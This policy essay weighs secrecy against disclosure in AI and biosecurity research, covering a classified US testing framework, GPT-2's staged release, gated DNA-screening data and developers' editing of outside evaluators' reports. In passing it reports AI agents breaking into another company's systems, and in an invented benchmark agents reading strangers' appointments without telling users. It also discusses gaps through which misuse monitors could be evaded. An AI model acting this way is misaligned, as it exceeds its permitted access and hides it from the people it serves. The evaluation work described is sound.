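The order does not authorise officials to require a licence or clearance for developing, publishing or releasing a model. It covers models, not papers, but it could still affect what a company writes about its model, because staff with security clearances who learned a classified test result couldn't include it in a public safety report.

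Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system and was still asking which models it covered and whether a developer could share a model with foreign governments.

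Semafor gives arguments for and against secrecy. The framework may mainly give the government early knowledge of what new models can do. That knowledge could help with both cyberattacks and defence, and any government would want to keep it private. There may also be little to hide yet, because the science of testing these models is immature. On the other hand, the United States doesn't use secret methods to approve medicines or test cars, and a secret process gives the public no reason to trust that officials can evaluate the models well.

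Secrecy also raises a fairness concern, because small developers can't prepare for rules that only their largest competitors have read. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right wanted the document published and that open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. According to Semafor, the White House had discussed the document with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic.

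There is a strong case for keeping the test tasks secret, because publishing them would spoil the test and could reveal which attacks the NSA expects or hopes to carry out. Those reasons don't apply to the rules on which kinds of model are covered, how long the review lasts, how a developer's secrets are protected and how a decision can be challenged, so the case for secrecy there is weak. The White House could publish the rules and keep the benchmark classified. At present, when a company announces that its model went through the process, readers don't know what that involved.

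### The withheld findings on encryption

In a joint statement in December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

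A delay makes sense here because no single vendor can repair a mathematical weakness. Everyone who uses the affected cryptography has to move to newer standards, and OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The two companies told defenders what to do without giving attackers the method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the White House's assessment that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

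Outsiders can't check that assessment or tell how freely the companies chose. The joint statement describes consultation and mentions no order, but VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likened the situation to a "secret regulatory regime". Officials can put considerable pressure on a company that wants government contracts without invoking a law. Companies in this position should disclose whether an agency asked them to withhold something, even if they can't say what it was. They could also publish a hash of the findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws.

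### A proposal for compulsory review

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers a system that would be mandatory for authors. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. He assumes that countries have agreed to such a halt and asks how they could check that nobody is continuing forbidden research.

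One of his 28 mechanisms is pre-publication review. Organisations and researchers likely to do forbidden work, such as today's leading AI companies, would have to send their results to an international authority before publishing. The authority would check that the work wasn't forbidden, perhaps using automated classifiers for speed. Researchers in high-risk fields would also have to stop working in public code repositories, because their results would otherwise be public before the review.

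Scher's review would have a different purpose from the five checks. A publication reviewer asks whether a detail gives an attacker additional help, while Scher's authority would ask whether the research advances AI in a forbidden direction. The authority could therefore reject a better training method that helps no criminal and approve a dangerous jailbreak for publication.

Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. They show that the United States has been willing to control private ideas, but both are narrower than his proposal, under which reviewers would have to judge general computer science research. The Atomic Energy Act covers a fairly well-defined technology, and the Invention Secrecy Act affects only people who apply for patents.

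The proposal's greatest weakness is that a secret project wouldn't submit anything. Scher reports an estimate that around half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight high-end AI chips provide, too little to detect reliably. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and relies mainly on other measures, such as whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, to find them. He ranks pre-publication review eighth among the 12 measures for organisations that have declared themselves. Review would mostly stop law-abiding researchers from accidentally spreading forbidden results, which has some value because published methods help secret projects too.

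### Prior restraint

US courts presume that a ban imposed before publication, known as a prior restraint, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Source code has some protection too, since a federal appeals court held in a 2000 encryption case that the First Amendment covers it. A law that required every high-risk AI team to get permission before publishing would face a serious constitutional challenge.

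Supporters can reply that the presumption isn't absolute and that procedure matters. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof there. An AI review law could have the same safeguards, and a paper could be published automatically if the government missed its deadline. Governments can also avoid much of the difficulty by attaching conditions to clearances and grants, which people can decline. But those conditions don't cover the companies that do most of the leading AI research with their own money.

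Compulsory review is also open to abuse. Scher warns that governments could misuse his mechanisms to suppress legitimate research or political opponents. An agency might cite security risks to hold back a paper because it shows that the agency's own AI system is unsafe. A judge who can read the full paper would protect against this better than an internal appeal.

### Vague criteria

Authors can't obey a rule without knowing what it covers. Scher leaves open which research a halt would forbid, and the White House hasn't published its framework. The biology policy is public, but it depends on whether experts would expect a harmful outcome with "non-trivial likelihood". One biologist may think 1% is trivial and another may not. A researcher who falsely declares a project safe can lose up to five years of federal life-science funding, so cautious scientists may avoid useful work that the policy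 might cover.

The usual argument against precise lists is that they go out of date. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the earlier policies covered a limited list of regulated pathogens, while the new one is based on the possible consequences of the research. This catches dangers that nobody thought to list, which is an advantage in AI, where a list of risky methods might be old within months. But officials could still make a flexible policy clear by publishing past decisions with the dangerous details removed and giving authors a quick answer before they start the work.

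### Research moving abroad

National rules may only change where research happens. In their statement on encryption, OpenAI and Anthropic point out that not all laboratories are American, and they cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Both companies have an interest in avoiding restrictions, but they found weaknesses of the same general kind within months of each other, so a third laboratory could well do the same.

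The objection that a foreign laboratory could eventually find the same weakness is stronger against banning research than against delaying publication. A delay still helps if defenders can use the extra months, for example to move to new encryption, but it achieves much less if no defence exists.

Scher answers the objection by proposing that the restrictions be international. That would remove the incentive to move between countries that had signed, but governments would have to agree first, and researchers could still move to countries that hadn't. The biology policy addresses part of the problem by barring US agencies from funding covered research in countries of concern, though it can't stop a foreign government from paying for the same work. An AI team can move even more easily, because it can take its code with it and rent computing power almost anywhere.

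## What can be released when the full work cannot, and who should decide?

The law rarely blocks publication of an AI paper, so authors who find something risky in a draft usually have to decide for themselves how much to release. They can publish some parts and withhold others, and they can let someone with less to gain from publication make the decision.

### Options between full release and silence

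| Option | Harm it prevents | What readers can still verify | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove details | Attackers copying a method, or strangers identifying a person | The results and the reasoning, but not the missing step | The rest of the paper gives the detail away |
| Delay until a fix | Attacks on users who can't yet install a repair | Everything, but later | No fix appears, or somebody else publishes first |
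| Release in stages | Harm that nobody foresaw | Each part as it comes out | Somebody leaks or rebuilds the parts still to come |
| Give gated access | Misuse by people who would fail the vetting | Vetted readers can check everything, and others rely on them | A recipient leaks it, or the gatekeeper is slow or biased |
| Send a private annex | Attackers learning what only defenders need | The main findings, and the rest if a recipient vouches for it | The recipient does nothing |
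| Withhold and say so | Any harm from the contents | That something is missing | Readers can't tell danger from embarrassment, and the notice attracts attention |

Delaying publication protects users while a vendor repairs a flaw, but it doesn't protect a person whom readers could identify from a chat log, because she will still be identifiable later. Authors have to remove the identifying details or restrict access to them permanently.

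Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges similar options on a four-level ladder: public, public with redactions, controlled access and delayed release. The ladder is meant to separate the evidence for a claim from the capability that the work creates. Drug companies, for instance, keep their manufacturing methods secret but publish the trial plans and side effects that a doctor needs to judge the drug.

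This test is useful for most safety research, but it works less well for a paper about an attack, because the working attack is often the evidence. The researchers can then ask an independent specialist to run the attack and vouch for the result by name. This is weaker than letting everyone try the attack, but much better than asking readers to trust the researchers.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. There were four sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the larger ones generally wrote better. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI released them over nine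 months:

| Month in 2019 | What OpenAI released |
| --- | --- |
| February | Model with 124 million parameters |
| May | Model with 355 million parameters, and sample outputs from all four sizes |
| August | Model with 774 million parameters, and a first report on social impacts |
| November | Model with 1.5 billion parameters, and an updated report |

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It considered three kinds of attacker: people with few skills, people who could program a tool such as a spam generator, and well-funded groups such as state hackers. It also gave outside researchers access to the larger models. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation fools people, and the University of Texas at Austin studied how to detect the model's writing. Two other partners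 studied bias and use by extremists. OpenAI released its sample outputs in May so that others could build detectors before the largest model came out.

The monitoring found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse on public forums. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the original announcement. It had declined by mid-May, and those involved showed little technical understanding. The warning therefore seems to have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about, though apparently not very capable ones.

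This is fairly weak evidence that the largest model was safe to release. Forum monitoring would miss state hackers, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. Until November, most outsiders could only misuse OpenAI's smaller models, which wrote less convincingly than the one it worried about most. OpenAI said only that signs of misuse would affect the timing of later releases, which is much vaguer than a threshold agreed in advance.

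Some researchers objected from the start to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, who then led machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University thought withholding the model would achieve little because it was much like what other groups were building.

Later events supported Lipton's point. In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released its largest model, a team from Brown University released its own version, partly to show that this was possible. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. By November OpenAI had accepted that secrecy was no longer workable, because it had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

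Staging therefore gave defenders about six months before others had a comparable model. That time is useful if defenders use it, as OpenAI's partners did, but nobody can tell how much harm it prevented, if any. A leak can shorten the period further. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service in 2022, intending to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

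### Gated access to data on DNA screening

OpenAI eventually released every version of GPT-2, but a 2025 paper in *Science* predicted that some of its own material would stay risky for much longer.

Companies that sell custom-made DNA screen each order for dangerous sequences, mostly by comparing it with known ones. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI design tools could rewrite a toxic protein so that an order for its DNA no longer looked dangerous. They worked in secret with partners from DNA companies and biosecurity organisations to improve the screening. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues then published the results in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025).

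| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Microsoft's researchers find the weakness, and screening companies soon patch it for the first toxin |
| July 2024 | The team tells DNA companies worldwide about the weakness and wider patches |
| December 2024 | It posts a preprint with many details removed |
| October 2025 | *Science* publishes a fuller paper |

Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the experts the team consulted disagreed. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. Peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details that the team had left out. The team restored a lot of the information and restricted access to the rest.

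The public paper describes the weakness, the general method and how well screening software caught the redesigned proteins before and after the patches. The tests covered variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them controlled toxins and ten from viruses. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page on Horvitz's website, also offers supplementary material to anyone. In Microsoft Research's podcast about the project, Tessa Alexanian, one of the authors, describes three restricted tiers:

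- The redesigned protein sequences, which would save an attacker some work.
- The same sequences with a record of which ones the screening software had caught. This is more sensitive because it would also save the attacker the trial and error.
- The complete software for producing and testing such sequences.

The team judged each item's marginal uplift by comparing what an attacker could do with it to what the attacker could do by assembling the open-source tools themselves. Alexanian says this allowed the team to publish more than it otherwise would have.

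The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, holds the restricted material. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. The process is meant to rule out unsuitable people instead of making everyone prove exceptional merit, so researchers without an institution can still apply if they explain why they have none. Rejected applicants receive the reasons and can dispute them.

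Under this arrangement, IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues withheld the supplementary data for a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, and directed requests for it to IBBIS as well, so they could reuse the existing access process.

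The scheme is probably the best available model for AI papers with lasting risks, because a sceptic can apply to see the evidence. Its weakness is that a critic who wants to show that the paper is wrong must apply to IBBIS, which has ties to both the paper's authorship and its funding. Alexanian, a co-author, is a technical lead at IBBIS, and Microsoft employs other authors and paid the endowment. Nothing suggests that IBBIS would treat a critic unfairly, but an appeal to somebody outside IBBIS would remove the doubt.

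### Review by the authors or their employer

Authors who review their own work can decide quickly, but the least careful of them can publish a result that all the others withhold. Suppose ten teams independently reach the same dangerous result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Nick Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, and Wasil and colleagues apply it to AI companies. If every team had an outside reader who caught half of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 40%.

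An employer can supply that reader from its security staff, give them access to confidential material and enforce the decision. Wasil and colleagues also propose storing withheld findings in private, time-stamped repositories. The time stamp would let researchers prove later that they had the result first, so they would lose less by waiting.

But a company also has reasons to publish or withhold that are unrelated to whether a detail is dangerous. Wasil and colleagues point out that papers attract investors and talented staff. A result that makes a product look bad can deter them.

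Companies can reduce this problem by consulting outside experts. At a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), Nick Sofroniew described how EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, assesses a model internally and then asks outside experts whether the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The company removed millions of viral sequences from the training data for its model ESM-3, which Sofroniew acknowledged made the model less useful for vaccine developers. The experts' advice improves the decision, but the company still chooses the experts and writes their questions.

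### Navaie's committee

Navaie proposes a committee for every decision to restrict part of a safety paper. It has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. If the subject involves a company's secrets, the company's own safety team can replace the outside expert. Even then, the committee needs a named external reviewer if the paper claims to reduce the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures, or if people will use it to justify releasing a system. If people will use the paper to justify a release, a standing body similar to an ethics board decides and keeps minutes.

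The members complete and sign a form with five parts:

1. Who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. How plausible that is, and how much harm it would do.
3. Whether redaction, summary figures or controlled access would be enough.
4. Which level of the disclosure ladder applies.
5. When, or under what condition, somebody will look at the decision again.

Any missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. A public log then records the level, the review date, the kinds of material withheld and the committee members' names. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a failure to lift the restriction on time. A fresh committee hears the challenge, and at least half its members must be new.

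Named members are an improvement on an anonymous "safety review", because a reader who doubts the decision knows whom to ask. The review date also helps, since otherwise nobody has to justify continued secrecy. But the committee meets only when somebody wants to withhold something, so authors who overlook a danger would never call it. It therefore guards against too much secrecy better than against careless publication. Every paper would still need a short check by one person outside the team, who could call the committee if something looked risky.

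Navaie's procedure also has no voting rule, and the *Science* paper shows why it needs one. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the paper's authors, told the National Academies workshop that reviewers' judgements depended on their personal tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers tended to have the most influence, because the authors kept removing information until everyone was satisfied.

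If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of objecting to a harmless detail, and one objection is enough to remove it, the detail is removed 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Requiring three objections lowers that to about 6%. These figures assume that the reviewers judge independently, which is unlikely if they discuss the paper first.

A majority vote is risky too, because four people may outvote the only one who understands the attack. A reasonable compromise would let any member pause publication of a detail for, say, two weeks. A longer delay would require a majority vote and a written account of the expected misuse. The wording of the question matters too. Sofroniew's company told its experts to focus on concrete, immediate risks, and he thought this might explain why they agreed fairly easily. That instruction might also make them miss a danger that is a few years away.

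Nobody has yet shown that the committee works. It is part of a wider code of research practice, which Navaie calls a well-specified proposal that still needs validation. The trial so far scored eight published papers against the code's principles and did not test the committee.

### Delay and weaker reproducibility

Wittmann recalls that screening companies fixed the original weakness within a week or two, and that deciding what to publish then took a year and a half to nearly two years. Some of that must have overlapped with technical work, since the whole project took about two years. A review that long is still far too slow for most AI research, where a result can be out of date in months. Later teams will probably need less time because they can copy the tiers and the application process. They should also set a deadline for the review. If the committee misses it, the authors can publish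 without the disputed detail and add it later.

Withholding material also makes errors harder to find, though there is some evidence that few people check. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. However, only one person coded the papers, and the 95% confidence interval for the share citing such a check runs up to about 28%. A new paper is also unlikely to cite a replication because nobody has had time to do one. The finding doesn't show that readers never use the material.

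Alexanian reports that specialists found the DNA-screening study more persuasive than earlier warnings because it contained actual results. Data matters even to people who don't repeat the work, so when a detail is necessary to check the main claim, authors should share it through gated access rather than withhold it completely. They should keep complete withholding for details that only an attacker would need.

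### The advantage to large laboratories

Unlike a company such as Microsoft, a doctoral student can't pay for a permanent gatekeeper. At the same workshop, Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, said that managed access would cost a lot and that independent academics and small companies would need help from government funders. Restrictions can also limit valuable material to researchers at famous universities, who can most easily prove they are legitimate. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* has two main principles, that access should be fair and that controls should increase with risk.

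A shared gatekeeper such as IBBIS is a partial answer, because one organisation can handle many papers. Another problem is that auditors may soften their criticism for fear of losing early access when the company whose work they examine decides who gets it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" should choose the recipients instead. This would help small groups as well as critics, provided the board doesn't simply pick the best-known names.

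A laboratory that pays for reviews and waits for approval may also fall behind a competitor that does neither. Navaie suggests that conferences and journals make the procedure a condition of acceptance for important safety claims, so that everyone faces the same expense and delay. That would work for academics who need publications, but it would have little effect on companies that post results on their own websites.

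### Secrecy used to hide bad results

Authors should be allowed to withhold how something works but required to report what happened. This rule is the best protection against a company that calls an embarrassing result dangerous. If an attack succeeds against a company's model 80% of the time, the prompts may be dangerous to publish, but the success rate seldom is. Reviewers should read the complete paper, including the part the authors want to withhold, so that they can check whether all the failed experiments are in that part.

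Navaie's log would make such abuse easier to spot, especially if one company restricts far more than others. But readers can't tell from a list of the kinds of material withheld whether the missing part would change their minds. The log should include a redaction statement, a public note on whether the authors removed material and whether the removal affects the conclusions. An outside reviewer should confirm the statement.

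### An invented paper and all five checks

Suppose a university team has built a benchmark of 150 office tasks for AI agents, such as rescheduling meetings and answering complaints. Thirty are practice tasks and 120 are hidden. The team ran four agents three times on each task, which produced 1,800 transcripts, and now wants to publish everything except the hidden tasks.

Volunteers lent their real mailboxes for the practice tasks. A defence ministry's supply office wrote ten of the hidden tasks, under a contract that requires the office's approval before any release. In 11 runs, agents found that a commercial calendar service would show them other customers' appointments. The service is still in use, and the company that runs it also sells one of the four agents.

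The lead author asks a security engineer and a privacy specialist from other institutions to join the review. The engineer reports the calendar flaw to the company immediately so that it can start on a fix while the review continues. They agree to disclose the flaw in 90 days. The paper is due online in 70, so its first version can report only that agents found a flaw in a commercial product. The methods section names every product the team used, and only one is a calendar service, so the team has to remove all the product names until the flaw is public.

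The company wants the 11 transcripts so that it can reproduce the flaw. They contain hidden tasks, so sharing them would give the company's own agent an unfair advantage in later tests. The team instead writes new instructions using two test accounts, and the company reproduces the flaw from those. The transcripts also contain the appointments of strangers who never agreed to take part. The team deletes these appointment details once the company has confirmed which customers the flaw affected.

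The privacy specialist checks the practice transcripts by asking a colleague to identify 20 volunteers from them, using a language model that runs on the university's machines. The colleague identifies three. The team could blur more details, but repeating the 360 practice runs with invented mailboxes is cheaper and safer.

On national security, the contract gives the ministry a veto over its ten tasks, although nobody on the team has a security clearance. The ministry lets the team publish the agents' overall scores but not describe the tasks. Readers couldn't tell what those ten tasks measure, so the team drops them. The best agent had solved 66 of the 120 hidden tasks on average, including four of the ministry's ten. Dropping the ten raises its score from 55.0% to 56.4%, and the team reports both figures.

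| Component | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall scores, uncertainty, settings | Publish now | Readers need them to judge the claims, and they reveal no tasks |
| Thirty practice tasks and answers | Publish now, with a canary string | They don't count towards the score |
| The team's own 110 hidden tasks | Withhold, print a hash, let an outside auditor check a sample | Publication would spoil the test |
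| Ten ministry tasks | Drop from the benchmark and say so | The contract forbids describing them |
| Practice transcripts from real mailboxes | Replace with new runs on invented mailboxes | A tester identified three of 20 volunteers |
| Transcripts of hidden tasks | Withhold, publish totals, show the auditor a random sample | They repeat the tasks and reveal answers |
| Grading code | Publish without the expected answers | Readers can check the method but not copy the answers |
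| Description of the calendar flaw | Tell the company now, publish after 90 days | Customers are at risk until the company fixes it |
| Script that exploits the flaw | Send only to the company, and reconsider after the fix | It would let unskilled criminals use the flaw, and readers don't need it |
| Source files and code repository | Clean, then publish | They may contain comments, passwords or saved chats |

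The team and the calendar company still disagree about publishing one breakdown of the results. In nine of the 11 runs, the agent read other people's appointments without telling its user, and six of those nine runs involved the company's own agent. The company asks the team to leave this out, saying it would help attackers. The security engineer asks which attacker would use it and for what, and the company can't say. The figures are embarrassing but don't help anyone exploit the flaw, so the team publishes them without naming the calendar service.

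The public log gives the names of all three reviewers and lists the hidden tasks, their transcripts, the product names, the flaw and the script as withheld. It gives the 90th day as the review date for everything connected with the flaw. By then the company has fixed its service, and the team publishes the product names and a description of the flaw. The team still withholds the script, because some businesses run the calendar software on their own servers and half of them haven't installed the update.

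## What may a developer remove from an outside evaluator's report?

In the invented office-task study, the calendar company could only ask the university to leave out an embarrassing result. An AI developer that lets outsiders test an unreleased model is usually in a stronger position, because before the evaluators see anything, they sign a contract that often gives the developer a say over what they publish.

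Developers have good reasons to want to remove material from a report. Their engineers know which setting would help an attacker and which figure a rival could use to learn how they train their models, while an evaluator may not recognise these after a week there. But a developer also loses customers and investors when a report is unfavourable. It can call an embarrassing passage confidential, and readers can't dispute that without seeing the passage.

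Suppose an evaluator tests a company's misuse monitor and drafts this passage: "The monitor missed 40 of 200 staged attacks. It doesn't read files above a certain size. Staff have known this since March but postponed the repair until after a product launch in June." The file-size gap is a security secret until the company fixes it, and the launch date is a commercial secret until June. The 20% miss rate and the postponement are only embarrassing, because they don't help an attacker get past the monitor or a rival build one. But a contract that lets the company remove "non-public information" would let it remove the whole passage, because none of it has been published.

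A case in medicine shows how a sponsor can use a veto over publication. In the late 1980s the maker of the thyroid drug Synthroid paid Betty Dong, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, to compare it with cheaper rivals. She found the drugs equivalent. Her contract forbade publication without the company's written consent, and she withdrew her paper in January 1995, shortly before the medical journal *JAMA* was due to print it. *JAMA* published it in 1997. No equally clear case is publicly known in AI, though a contract like hers would help keep one hidden.

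### OpenAI's contracts in November 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with organisations that test its models before release. An evaluator may publish research based on the work under three conditions:

1. The use isn't commercial.
2. The publication discloses none of OpenAI's confidential information, unless OpenAI has given written permission in advance.
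3. OpenAI has reviewed the publication and approved it in writing.

All three apply together, so even a paper with no secrets needs approval. The definition of confidential information is also very wide. It covers the output of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the planned publication date, anything the evaluator discovered by using that model, the evaluator's own work for OpenAI, and the terms of the contract. Because the terms are confidential, an evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers about the approval clause.

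Another, milder excerpt ends confidentiality for most information, except trade secrets, two years after disclosure. It also lets researchers publish non-commercial results from models already available to the public. The two-year limit doesn't help much, because by then a report on a model's risks may be mostly of historical interest.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Those are reasonable grounds, but the clause on approval doesn't limit OpenAI to them or set a deadline for its answer. The company also says that no payment depends on an evaluator's results, and it points to reports that evaluators published after such a review, including METR's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on o1. These reports show that OpenAI does approve critical outside work, but readers can't tell from them what the drafts contained or whether OpenAI refused to approve other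 reports.

OpenAI had described much the same arrangement four months earlier, in its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Once a model was public, evaluators could publish freely about it if they had tested it independently, but they needed approval to publish results from before its release. OpenAI also had the final say over what its system cards, the documents it publishes about each model's abilities and risks, included from their reports.

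An evaluator can therefore avoid the approval clause by waiting for the release and testing the model as an ordinary customer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to METR's past evaluations and labels its report on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and its reports on OpenAI's models as partnerships. Such labels are easy to add and useful to readers. But an ordinary customer can't study how a company uses its models internally and usually can't read a model's unedited reasoning, so evaluators who want to examine these have to negotiate with the company.

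### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR negotiated better terms for a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then approved the non-public information about itself that METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four.

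According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, none of the companies had the right to approve the public text. They received a draft one week before publication, which METR described as notice, not a request for approval. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

Companies could still redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR therefore put a redaction statement at the top of the report, saying that, apart from cases noted in the text, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". If a redaction had been highly relevant, METR would have said so, much as a financial auditor qualifies an opinion when some of a company's records are missing.

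The statement is valuable because METR had read the material it vouches for. Its weakness is that METR alone judged what was important. METR acknowledges that this judgment was subjective, and that companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, with no note in the text to mark the removals. An outsider might have considered some of these details important.

METR also let companies leave the pilot silently at any point before they approved information for the report. This can bias the published record more than any redaction. Suppose 20 of 100 companies would receive a damaging finding, and half of those 20 leave while all the others stay. Ten of the remaining 90 have a damaging finding, so readers see a rate of 11% instead of 20%. Readers also can't tell whether a developer missing from METR's report declined the invitation, never received one or left partway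 through.

METR acknowledges that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected both its acceptance of the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Careful writers drop weak claims, but if an evaluator holds unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones, its report will be too kind even if every sentence is true. METR stands by its conclusions and calls for clearer standards on disclosure in future assessments.

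The new terms didn't immediately become the rule. In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard confidentiality agreement again. METR (2026) says at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text, so readers can at least take this into account. But a communications team's main job is to protect the company's reputation, which makes it a strange choice for a review that is supposed to cover confidentiality and accuracy.

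### The Hugging Face report and the monitoring review

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research published their report on the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Reuters reports that OpenAI removed non-public information from it. METR and Redwood also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They told readers about these changes and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

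The changes of emphasis and tone deserve more attention than the redactions. Readers can see a redaction and ask about it, but they cannot tell that a sentence was softened unless the evaluator says so. Emphasis is rarely confidential, so a developer seldom has a security or commercial reason to control it. A developer that disagrees with the tone could write a reply for the evaluator to print beside the report.

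METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually received. But they acknowledged that when drafting and redacting the report, they had also considered the risk that an overly harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside evaluators after a serious incident. That worry is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether a statement about this investigation was true.

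Their investigation also shows that a report can be incomplete even when nothing is redacted. The researchers received a more complete set of agent transcripts only on the last of their three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they hadn't noticed the gaps, they would have written their report from partial evidence, and their redaction statement would still have been true.

Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot review of how the company monitors its own agents. They gave OpenAI a full 61-page internal report but, as CNA reported, agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions.

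OpenAI had a better security argument here than in the other cases, because the review concerned defences in use. The evaluators had found vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes. A detailed public report could have helped somebody evade the monitor. That doesn't justify hiding the existence of redactions. A note that OpenAI removed two paragraphs about the monitor's settings would let readers know the summary is incomplete while giving an attacker almost no help.

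The summary appeared about two months after the Hugging Face report and had stricter terms, but those terms were probably older, because the review had started more than a month before the Hugging Face report came out. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

### The October 2026 negotiations

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. He wanted them to be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days that evaluators should have "editorial independence", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access". Later that month the companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence, which included independent evaluation but didn't specify how it should work.

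Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As recently as 5 October, they were asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, according to one person, the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators appeared to have evolved.

Both companies gave Reuters a different account:

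| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General reply | Significant control doesn't accurately describe all its discussions | It isn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports |
| What evaluators control | For those it has worked with before: methods, criteria, conclusions and what to publish | Whether to disclose that OpenAI made major redactions |
| What the company keeps | For new evaluators: the right to comment on reports and approve them | The right to redact confidential information |

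Anthropic's denial is only partial, since the word "control" could still describe some of the discussions. Its distinction between old and new evaluators is also odd. It says newcomers need time to learn how its models work and to establish a relationship. That is a good reason to comment on their drafts, because they are more likely to misunderstand something, but a much weaker reason to have a veto. A new evaluator that hopes to earn more freedom also has an incentive to make its first report mild. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator but was still working out how Faculty would report its findings.

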